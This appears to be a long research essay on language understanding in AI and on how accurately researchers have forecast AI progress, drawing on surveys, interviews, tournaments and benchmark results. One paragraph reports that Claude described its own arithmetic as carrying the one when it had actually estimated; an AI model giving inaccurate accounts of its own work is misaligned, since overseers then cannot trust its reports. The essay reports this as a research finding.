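Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, so understanding an expression requires working out the intention behind it. A language model trained only to predict text is trained on many expressions but never on the intentions. They conclude that it can't learn meaning, no matter how much text it gets.

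Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can manage small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but the reply "Cool idea, great job!" satisfies A because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help. GPT-2 produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

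Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning if its training data connects words to something else, such as pictures or the results of running a program. Developers train today's chatbots on images and on people's ratings of their answers as well as on text. The strict argument therefore applies to GPT-2 and to the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, but not clearly to any leading model of 2026.

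### Replies to the argument

In one reply, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the definition, arguing in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine exists, and a reader understands it by connecting it with energy, friction and impossibility. Text contains a lot of information about such relations. Bender and Koller would answer that this account leaves out how people use language to communicate about a world they share.

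William Merrill and colleagues accepted more of the original framework and asked in 2021 what could be learned indirectly from text. Programmers often write statements that two expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner given enough of these statements could reproduce the relations between meanings, as long as each expression has the same value everywhere. If the value can change with the context, as it does for "here" or "yesterday", no computer program could reproduce them for some languages. These results support Bender and Koller for some languages and contradict them for others, and human language has features of both kinds.

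The practical part of the argument is easier to check. Bender and Koller argued that to keep giving sensible answers without learning meaning, an octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, because people always have new things to say. Chatbots now respond usefully to requests that nobody has made before. Either they have learned something about meaning, or useful answers to new situations require less knowledge of meaning than Bender and Koller thought.

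Bender and Koller also wrote that meaning would seem to be learnable from form, contrary to their argument, if a model trained on separate collections of text in two languages learned to translate as accurately as one trained on translations. They noted that one could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Large language models translate very well, but they don't properly test this because their training text can include translations. Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues found in 2023 that the training text of Google's PaLM contained more than 30 million sentences paired with their translations.

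Researchers remain divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that it could, in some nontrivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Bender has not changed her mind, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

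### Looking for understanding inside the networks

*On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) reports on a workshop held a month before Mitchell's newspaper essay appeared. The thirty participants agreed that "understanding" was ill-defined and had no accepted measure, which means her essay had set no test that a machine could pass. The participants instead listed abilities that accompany understanding in people, such as forming abstract concepts, building causal models of situations, and knowing how one's own thinking works. Researchers can look for these abilities in machines.

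There is good evidence that networks build partial models of what they process. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the discs' positions from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers to change a disc, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

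But these internal models can be shallow. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the law it had learned made no physical sense. Anthropic's researchers also found that Claude gave a wrong account of its own arithmetic. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, but when they asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as schools teach.

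The models' reliability is similarly uneven. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found that models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but often could not apply them. GPT-4o explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. The car-wash question of February 2026 is a more recent example. People also misapply concepts they can define, though seldom ones this simple.

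Mitchell has since used a test that comes close to what she asked for in 2018. The test, ConceptARC, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each built around a simple idea such as "inside" or "same". In October 2025 she and her colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 matched people's accuracy when it received the grids as text. They also asked for the rule behind each answer, and o3's rules relied on surface details, such as the numbers that stood for colours, considerably more often than people's did. Mitchell had called GPT-2's text "astoundingly humanlike" in 2019, so she was not arguing that machines would fail to sound human. Because her team checked the rules as well as the answers, a later model could prove the claim about understanding wrong.

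## Did hands-on experience bias the forecasts?

In 2018, Mitchell wrote that she was certain two optimistic predictions would fall short. One of her reasons was that she had seen similar predictions fail during her decades in AI. Such experience can improve a forecast or distort it. At least five explanations of how it might distort forecasts are worth testing. Three imply that people who build AI systems expect progress later than it comes, and two imply that they expect it earlier.

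### What each explanation predicts

People who build language systems often see them fail and know how much work each small gain takes. If this experience makes them too cautious, their forecasts for language tasks should be later than those of other AI researchers.

Builders' estimates of past progress can certainly imply very late dates. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, discusses an informal survey by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come in the past twenty years. Most of the subfields had apparently covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, with little sign of speeding up. If a field takes T years to cover a fraction f of the distance and keeps the same pace, the time it still needs is

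years left = T × (1 − f) / f

With T = 20, this gives 180 years if f = 0.1 and 380 years if f = 0.05. Yet researchers in other surveys said human-level AI was only thirty or forty years away. Grace suggests several possible reasons, including that people may underestimate how long their own projects will take when asked directly, and that Hanson's sample may have been too small to mean much.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, gave a different reason for pessimism in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and general methods that use far more computation do better. One of his examples was speech recognition in the 1970s, when statistical models beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech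 sounds and the vocal tract. If Sutton is right, we would expect learning from data to be underrated by researchers who build in knowledge by hand, but not by those who train neural networks.

Mitchell's reason was the memory of earlier disappointments, which Muehlhauser (2016) documents. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", and the US government cancelled its funding for translation research. After about 1973, few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, all based on extending trends in computing power. In 1984, when companies were excited about programs that imitated specialists' decisions, senior researchers held a panel to warn of a coming "AI winter". Its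 moderator, Drew McDermott, described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. If such memories bias forecasts, veterans should be more cautious than newcomers about all of AI, including language.

Who enters the field could create the opposite bias. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers. AI researchers should then forecast earlier dates than equally well-informed people outside the field, and those who work on general AI should forecast earlier dates still. AI Impacts puts the bias at roughly decades, based on a gap of about twenty years between the forecasts of general-AI researchers and those of other AI researchers. It concedes that the gap might instead come from a real difference in expertise.

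In AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor blame this overconfidence on the field's culture. In their account, deep learning researchers believe that a new problem needs only new training examples, so they treat doctors or social workers as data labellers and never learn what those jobs involve. They also tend to call a problem solved when a benchmark score is high, although it often takes another five or ten years to turn a successful prototype into a product. And because sceptics were wrong about neural networks before, they dismiss new objections too easily. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, researchers' forecasts should be too early for when AI will do whole jobs or work reliably, and less so for when it will reach benchmark scores.

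Narayanan and Kapoor accept that Sutton's argument works for narrow tasks with clear right answers, including some language tasks. They think it fails for messier problems, such as car financing, where a team of data scientists struggled to decide what its program should predict.

### Seniority, citations and region

Grace and colleagues tested whether experience affected answers to the 2016 survey, but only for the question about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They used a regression to estimate how each characteristic of a respondent changes the expected wait, holding the others constant. They modeled the logarithm of the wait, so a characteristic with coefficient b multiplies the wait by e^b. The table converts their coefficients to these multipliers and adds approximate 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors. The figures for citations and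 seniority compare people one standard deviation apart.

| Characteristic | Multiplies the expected wait by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.17 |
| More years since starting a PhD | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.42 |
| First degree in Europe, compared with Asia | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.56 |
| First degree in North America, compared with Asia | 2.86 | 1.90 to 4.30 |
| Naming years instead of percentages | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.99 |

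Grace and colleagues concluded that neither citations nor seniority predicted the answers, but the uncertainty ranges are wide enough to allow a modest effect. Senior researchers might have expected waits anywhere from slightly shorter to about 40% longer than their less senior colleagues did. If they expected longer waits, that would fit the idea that they remember past disappointments.

Where respondents had studied mattered far more. In the combined forecasts, those with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at everything in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74. The gap was much smaller for some specific jobs. Asian graduates expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10.2 years and North American graduates in 10.6, but for shop assistants the forecasts were 10 and 20 years. Nobody has shown why the groups differed. It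 seems unlikely that their experience of building systems differed enough to explain the gap, which is a reason to doubt that hands-on experience explains most of the disagreement among researchers.

The 2019 survey gave similar results. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, neither respondents' citation counts nor whether they worked at a university or a company predicted when they expected human-level AI. People who had studied in Asia again gave earlier dates, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of characteristics tested.

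Memories of earlier failures in AI probably had little direct effect on the 2016 answers. The median respondent had been in the field for six years, and so had started around 2010, long after the failures that Muehlhauser describes. About two-thirds of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only about a tenth said the first half. Most had therefore noticed the acceleration, but respondents were still too pessimistic about language. Older researchers may have passed their caution on to students, however, as Muehlhauser's sources suggest happened in the 1980s. In that case veterans and newcomers would be equally cautious, and comparing them would not reveal the influence of the earlier failures.

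### What the surveys leave out

None of these results compares people who had built language systems with people who had not. Respondents were asked which area they had worked in longest, but the published regression does not include their answers. The survey probably reached few language specialists anyway, because most of them publish at conferences it did not sample.

The respondents' pessimism about language tasks is therefore weak evidence that building language systems makes people pessimistic. To show that, someone would have to find that the language specialists gave later dates than the other respondents.

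The closest published comparison of subfields uses a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who asked almost the same question about machines outperforming people as Grace and colleagues did. The median date was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers in the Grace survey. Grace and colleagues considered these differences tiny. The median among non-experts in Walsh's survey was 2039, more than twenty years earlier than in either expert group. AI Impacts' argument would imply the opposite if the non-experts were as well informed as the experts, but they presumably were not.

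AI Impacts' claim has better support within the field. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes an earlier survey whose respondents included highly cited AI researchers and people at conferences on general AI. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and the general-AI groups gave the earliest dates. Optimists may well choose that subfield, but this does not show that they were wrong, since the date has not arrived.

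Forecasts about human-level AI may also be poor predictors of forecasts for language. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant correlation between when respondents expected human-level AI and when they expected specific milestones. So even if seniority had strongly affected the answers about human-level AI, it might not have affected those about essays or translation.

AI Impacts repeated Hanson's approach with the 2016 respondents, asking how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. By the formula above, someone who had worked for six years and thought their area had come a fifth of the way would be forecasting another 24 years. AI Impacts shows the resulting dates only in a graph that combines all the areas. Separate dates for language would show whether people who had watched its progress closely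 were the most pessimistic about it.

Other answers suggest that people are more cautious in forecasting the automation of work they know well. Respondents who named years gave machines an even chance of replacing truck drivers within 10 years, surgeons within 30, and AI researchers within 50. They may have understood difficulties in their own job that they overlooked in others, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the longer forecast for AI researchers could also be unbiased, if AI research really is harder to automate.

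Respondents were also asked about the misunderstandings behind people's fears of AI. Of the 74 who answered, 13 said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress, and only 2 said that people overestimate it. Most researchers who commented on this evidently considered themselves more cautious than the public, but a question about fears invited that kind of answer.

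### What language researchers remember expecting

In April 2025, Quanta Magazine published interviews with 19 current and former language researchers about how large language models had changed their field. Many remembered being surprised. Tom McCoy, now at Yale University, recalled that colleagues in the summer of 2017 considered working on transformers and decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts of Stanford University gave GPT-3 logic questions in 2020, expecting its failures to show that it had only memorised its answers. He then had to admit to colleagues that it was "much more than a party trick".

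Some of these memories fit Sutton's argument. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, telling language researchers that its design owed little to knowledge of language. Most of the audience dismissed it as "just hacks". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, and said the surprise was that it "could do amazing things" with enough data. Nazneen Rajani, a former student of his, recalled that he was unimpressed when their reading group discussed the transformer, while the students thought it looked like a turning point. But older researchers were not alone in missing the transformer's importance. McCoy, whose team also dismissed it, was near the start of a research career.

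Other memories fit the idea that people who build systems judge future progress by how much work past progress took. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the topics of recent doctoral students and thought work that had taken a student five years could now be reproduced in a month. Someone used to measuring progress in doctoral theses would have expected the same results much later.

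Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* and heard similar accounts of how the speed of progress had changed. One said that researchers had spent about 20 years gradually improving at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Several said that programs now reach superhuman scores on new benchmarks in a few years or even months. But the interviewees disagreed about whether anyone should have expected this. Some called building ever larger models an obvious idea with reliable results. Others said that earlier attempts had brought diminishing returns and that the new abilities were a surprise.

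These memories are unreliable evidence of what people expected. Gururaja and colleagues held their interviews between November 2022 and May 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 were coming out, and anyone who had seen those systems could easily misremember scaling as obvious. Others may exaggerate their surprise because a dramatic change makes a better story. Quanta also edited its interviews for length and clarity. Statements from 2016 show that scaling was not obvious to everyone. Hinton said that faster computers and more data would keep progress rapid, but Clark and Etzioni called the idea that these might be enough for science exams startling.

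Remarks from 2018 are more reliable because they describe expectations from only months earlier, which left little time for memory to change them. That November, Sebastian Ruder, who had helped develop a method for adapting pretrained language models, told The New York Times that systems like BERT were a "wake-up call". In the version that Pulse republished, the reporter wrote that Ruder and other researchers had assumed language technology had hit a ceiling. About a month later, Ruder wrote in *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP* (2018) that programs had solved the common-sense test SWAG "unexpectedly quickly". These remarks are good evidence that some builders had been too pessimistic, but they don't show that builders were more pessimistic than anyone else.

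Samuel Bowman, who had helped create the GLUE benchmark, was also cautious in the same newspaper report, calling BERT a step towards "still-faraway goals", such as summarising and combining large, messy collections of information to help people make important decisions. By February 2025, OpenAI was selling a tool that searched the web and turned hundreds of sources into a report. If that counts, the goal was a little over six years away, so "faraway" was misleading by the ten-year threshold. If the tool has to be reliable enough for important decisions, Bowman may still be right.

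Bowman told Quanta that most researchers in the BERT period assumed transformers would not get much better without new breakthroughs. Bowman checked the results that teams submitted to the benchmark's leaderboard and noticed that more and more of the gains came from scaling up old or simple ideas. This is also a recollection, but that kind of experience could plausibly improve a forecast, because Bowman saw everyone's results as they arrived, while most builders watched one system improve slowly.

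### The named forecasters compared

The table lists some of the forecasters this report covers, what they had built, and how their forecasts turned out. Forecasts with dates come first.

| Forecaster | Had built | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | A program that tells the story of a video, by 2019 | About 4 years too early, or more |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | Common sense by 2025 | None on a lenient standard; up to 1.5 years too early, or more, on a strict one |
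| Peter Clark | The exam program Aristo | Aristo passes a whole fourth-grade exam in 2017 | About 6 years too early |
| Noriko Arai | The Todai Robot exam programs | A pass in the University of Tokyo's exam by 2021 | About 4 years too early |
| Rodney Brooks | Robots | A conversational agent with long-term memory in use in 2025 | None, though Brooks disagrees |
| Ernest Davis | Formal theories of everyday reasoning | Programs might well answer simple common-sense questions by 2025 | None, but heavily hedged |
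| Sebastian Ruder | A method for adapting language models | Pretrained language models in general use by mid-2019 | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | Computers may take "a very long time" to understand jokes | Too pessimistic; 6 to 9 years |
| The three exam contest winners | Programs using search and statistics | Scores of 80% need deeper reasoning | Probably wrong about the method |
| Gary Marcus | Models of how people learn language | Thinking machines not "anytime soon", with a list of tasks none could do | Too pessimistic about at least three of the tasks |
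| Melanie Mitchell | A program that finds analogies | Progress needs a step back from bigger networks | Too pessimistic about language |
| Oren Etzioni | Programs that collect facts from the web | Human common sense is a long way off | Open until November 2028 |

Whenever a dated forecast was clearly wrong, the forecaster had expected the result too early. The undated statements that can be judged were all too pessimistic about either the timing or the method. Hinton made both kinds of error within two years, so differences in temperament between forecasters can't fully explain the pattern.

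One likely reason is that people judge their own projects differently from other people's. Clark and Arai gave dates for systems that their own teams were building. Project leaders tend to underestimate how long their work will take, and they also need a target that seems worth funding. The pessimistic statements were mostly about what existing approaches could achieve, or what it would take to get much further. The 2016 survey fits this account, because its respondents also gave dates, but for tasks that most of them were not working on, and they were too pessimistic about language.

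The difference could also come from the tasks, since whole exams and videos needed several abilities at once, while jokes and multiple-choice questions could be handled in text alone. Marcus's 2014 forecast about computers like the one in *Her* may also be an exception among the forecasts that gave dates, because on a lenient reading it was ten years too pessimistic.

None of the five explanations fits the cases neatly. Clark's forecast had the largest error on the optimistic side, even though Aristo had been getting questions wrong for years. If seeing failures made builders cautious about their own tasks, Clark should have been among the most cautious people in the table.

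Sutton's argument fits Levesque and his colleagues well, because they expected hand-written knowledge to solve the Winograd schemas. But attachment to hand-written knowledge can't be the only cause of such errors. The winner of the 2016 exam contest used search and statistics, yet thought a better program would need deeper reasoning. Davis, who had spent a career on formal theories of common sense, thought it possible that programs would answer simple common-sense questions within ten years.

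Earlier disappointments seem to have affected people in opposite ways. Mitchell became sceptical of optimistic predictions. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field ignored them, yet he was still among the most optimistic forecasters about common sense and video. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that such researchers had instead learned to distrust sceptics. Since the same history can explain both reactions, it does not help much in predicting anyone's error.

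Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation best fits the errors of Clark and Arai, whose systems did well on parts of an exam long before any system could pass the whole exam. But Clark and Arai knew what the exams required, because their teams had studied them for years. Ordinary optimism about their own projects explains the errors at least as well.

### How much the comparison can bear

Ten people or groups are too few to establish a general tendency, and their errors are not independent. They read the same papers and saw the same results, and several of them failed to foresee the same change in method, pretraining. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees also described researchers crowding into whichever approach is working and abandoning the others, which makes many of them more likely to be wrong at the same time.

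Hands-on experience is also correlated with school of thought, because researchers chose whether to build neural networks based on whether they believed machines could learn language from data. Hinton's optimism about common sense may have come from decades of building networks, or it may have led him to build them. The table doesn't show which came first.

It also has no control group of similar people who made forecasts about the same tasks without having built anything. The nearest thing to one is the exam contest, where Daniel Lemire, whose research was on databases and fast software, predicted future scores more accurately than the winners did. But in January 2017 another outsider, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, was too optimistic about speech recognition after relying on an enthusiastic expert. Two outsiders aren't enough to show what experience adds, whether their errors were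 in different directions or one of them made hardly any error.

### When the method changes

There is more support for a narrower claim, that experience with a method may help people forecast what it will soon do but mislead them when another method replaces it or when it is applied at a far larger scale than they have worked with.

Ruder's forecasts from the summer of 2018 are a good test, because they came a few months before BERT. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Ruder compared language research with computer vision. For years, vision researchers had started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Language researchers usually started only from pretrained word vectors, which typically raised scores by two or three percentage points. The new pretrained language models often improved on the best earlier results by 10 to 20 percent. Ruder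 thought it "very likely" that language practitioners would switch to them within a year, and they did.

The same essay was less accurate about where the method would lead. Ruder wrote that most common-sense knowledge was hard to learn from text alone and would have to come from other sources. He also thought a single model was poorly suited to some tasks, such as following the characters in a story. Yet by the end of 2019 language models scored about as well as people on the Winograd schemas, and single models later answered questions about whole stories. The essay was right about the adoption of the method as it stood in 2018, but much larger models overcame many of the limits Ruder described. GPT-3, for example, was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor.

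People with experience of scaling had a different view. In the newspaper report about BERT, Jeff Dean, who oversaw Google's AI work and had built much of its computing infrastructure, called BERT "a first thrust" and expected more processing power to produce machines that handled language better. He was right, but he gave no date, and his claim was vague enough to be hard to refute.

The exam contest winners, by contrast, correctly judged the limits of their own methods. Their only mistake was about what any better method would need to include.

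However, people who build with a method usually believe in it, so if the method succeeds, their experience will seem to have taught them something. Earlier researchers had just as much experience with their own methods. Muehlhauser records that in the mid-1980s, supporters of expert systems imagined combining the knowledge of many doctors in a program that would be better than any one of them. Neural network researchers were optimistic at about the same time, but they lacked the data and computing power to show what their method could do, and other techniques overtook it. If the table also covered those decades, experience with one's own method would probably look much less helpful.

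The mathematician Claude Shannon had described both sources of error by 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Shannon thought that people's forecasts are usually "far too conservative" because they extend progress in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. He also thought that people miss "great and sudden mutations" because they rely on past trends. Pretraining led to both errors because it was a new method that then improved rapidly with scale. Anyone who extended the trends of 2016 would have made the same mistake, whether or not they had ever trained a network, so this explanation doesn't assume that hands-on experience biased the forecasts.

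### Data that would settle the question

A fair test would ask people from different subfields for dates on the same set of tasks, some of which fall within each person's own field. Suppose that language builders (L) and vision builders (V) both forecast language tasks and vision tasks. Let e(L, V) be the average error in years that language builders make on vision tasks, and so on, with early results again counting as positive errors. The effect of working on a task is then

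D = ½ × { [e(L, L) − e(V, L)] + [e(V, V) − e(L, V)] }

Each difference compares builders with outsiders on the same task, so a task that surprised everyone equally does not affect D. Averaging the two differences cancels out any general optimism in one of the groups. A positive D means builders are more cautious about their own tasks than outsiders are, and a negative D means they are more optimistic. For example, if language builders' forecasts for language are 4 years too late, vision builders' are 3 years too late, and both groups forecast vision correctly, D is half a year. Looking only at the language builders' 4-year error would greatly exaggerate the effect of experience.

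Such a study would need more people than the 2016 survey had. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 years and each person answers only one question, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-year effect would require about 90 people in each of the four combinations of group and task, or 180 for each kind of task. In 2016, between 27 and 47 people answered each language question. Asking each person about several tasks would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's errors tend to be correlated.

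The survey would also have to record which methods respondents had used and for how long, and whether each task was part of their current project. The organisers could then separate the effect of experience with language from the effects of loyalty to a method and optimism about one's own work. To test whether a change in method affected forecasts, they would need to survey the same people again after the change. The 2019 survey tried this, but with too few people to reach a conclusion.

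The organisers of the 2016 survey could still compare respondents' research areas with their answers on the eleven language tasks to check whether language specialists answered differently from the others, although the groups would be very small.

Another record of language researchers' views dates from just before BERT. In the weeks before the September 2018 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference, the organisers of one session sent experts a few broad questions (Ruder, *The 4 Biggest Open Problems in NLP*). The respondents, who included well-known builders of neural networks such as Kyunghyun Cho, Chris Dyer and Richard Socher, named what they saw as the field's biggest open problems (Kamper, Ruder and Gouws, 2018, *Frontiers in Natural Language Processing Expert Responses*). A scorer could check which of those problems later models solved, and whether the builders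 had chosen differently from the other respondents. But a list of open problems has no dates, so it can't show how long researchers expected those problems to stay hard.

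## How to weigh a forecast made today

Nobody has run a study that separates the effect of experience from everything else, so anyone judging a new forecast has to work from a short and uneven record. It suggests five questions:

1. Does the forecast name a date and a test? If not, nobody can show that it was wrong.
2. Does it concern the result or the method? The exam contest winners were right that word matching was nearly exhausted, but probably wrong about what would replace it.
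3. Has the forecaster worked with the method that is driving progress now? Such experience seems to help until another method takes over.
4. Would the answer survive rewording? The experts of 2016 were usually more cautious about language tasks when the survey asked for percentages instead of years.
5. How far have the forecaster's dates slipped? Someone who always names a ten-year wait will occasionally be right by luck.

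The method driving progress changes every few years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well), more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models work as agents. Of these, someone who stopped building language systems in 2020 probably has experience only with pretraining.

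Rewording a forecast can change its meaning even when the survey reports its question accurately. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert thought this assumption 80% likely to hold, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Under the same assumption, the experts' 75% date was 2065, which gives an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so an even chance falls around 2057. Medians of separate answers can't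 strictly be multiplied, but a reader who took 2050 as the even-odds date would be several years too early.

A predicted date that keeps moving later suggests that the forecaster always says the event is the same number of years away, while one that keeps moving earlier suggests that the forecaster is too slow to respond to news. Someone who used all the available information would move the date earlier about as often as later, because a forecast should already allow for foreseeable news.

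### The 2022 tournament

Newer forecasts can help answer these questions, since most specify dates and tests. From June to October 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

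Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
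| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were least surprised by the reading comprehension result. On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, so expertise seems to have helped. But across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

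The experts' advantage over the superforecasters on AI may come partly from general optimism about technology, as well as from knowledge of the method. They expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when the median expert had expected 600,000 and the median superforecaster 320,000.

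Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions somewhat favored these rules, since many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. It still makes sense to compare any forecast with the trend before considering who made it.

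A good short-term record is also weak evidence about a forecaster's long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risk for the rest of the century.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this group seemed especially likely to overestimate progress.

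| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
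| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. Epoch AI's reviewer admits to the same overreaction and expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%.

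Many respondents argued that Cybench was hard instead of extrapolating from its past scores. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to their models' hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, some pointed out that scores usually climb quickly to their ceiling once they start rising, but this did not happen that year.

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. A stated range is therefore more trustworthy for a test with a history of scores than for a fast-growing business.

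People who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate on the five benchmarks than those who expected it later. Some of the most bullish forecasters were too optimistic. The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, relative to other forecasters, one team member did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two other members did worst on RE-Bench, all because they expected too much progress.

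### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress. AI experts had done better but still expected too little, and company leaders had expected slightly too much. He suggests readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

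Todd also underestimated progress. In 2025 he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected, but models reached 94% by September. He says he had expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to partly return to the older pace, and had misjudged how scores grow. When scores rise by a steady multiple, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%.

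The largest error concerned famous problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

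Todd has argued since early 2025 that progress would be fast, so he had some stake in this verdict, and he chose which forecasts to score. But he reports his own misses, and most of the numbers are easy to check. The bigger limitation is that all the forecasts he scored covered the same 18 months.

### Why "experts are always too slow" fails

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. In Todd's results and those of the tournament, progress came sooner than experts predicted. But the survey for 2025 was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and company leaders have predicted advances a little too early. In the 2010s, Clark and Arai also gave dates for whole exams that turned out to be too early.

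A correction that suits one benchmark can be badly wrong for another. On Cybench, the median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47, or 1.74 times as much. Multiplying the expected gain on FrontierMath by the same factor would have raised a nearly perfect forecast from 40% to 68%. On SWE-bench Verified, it would have produced an impossible forecast of 112%.

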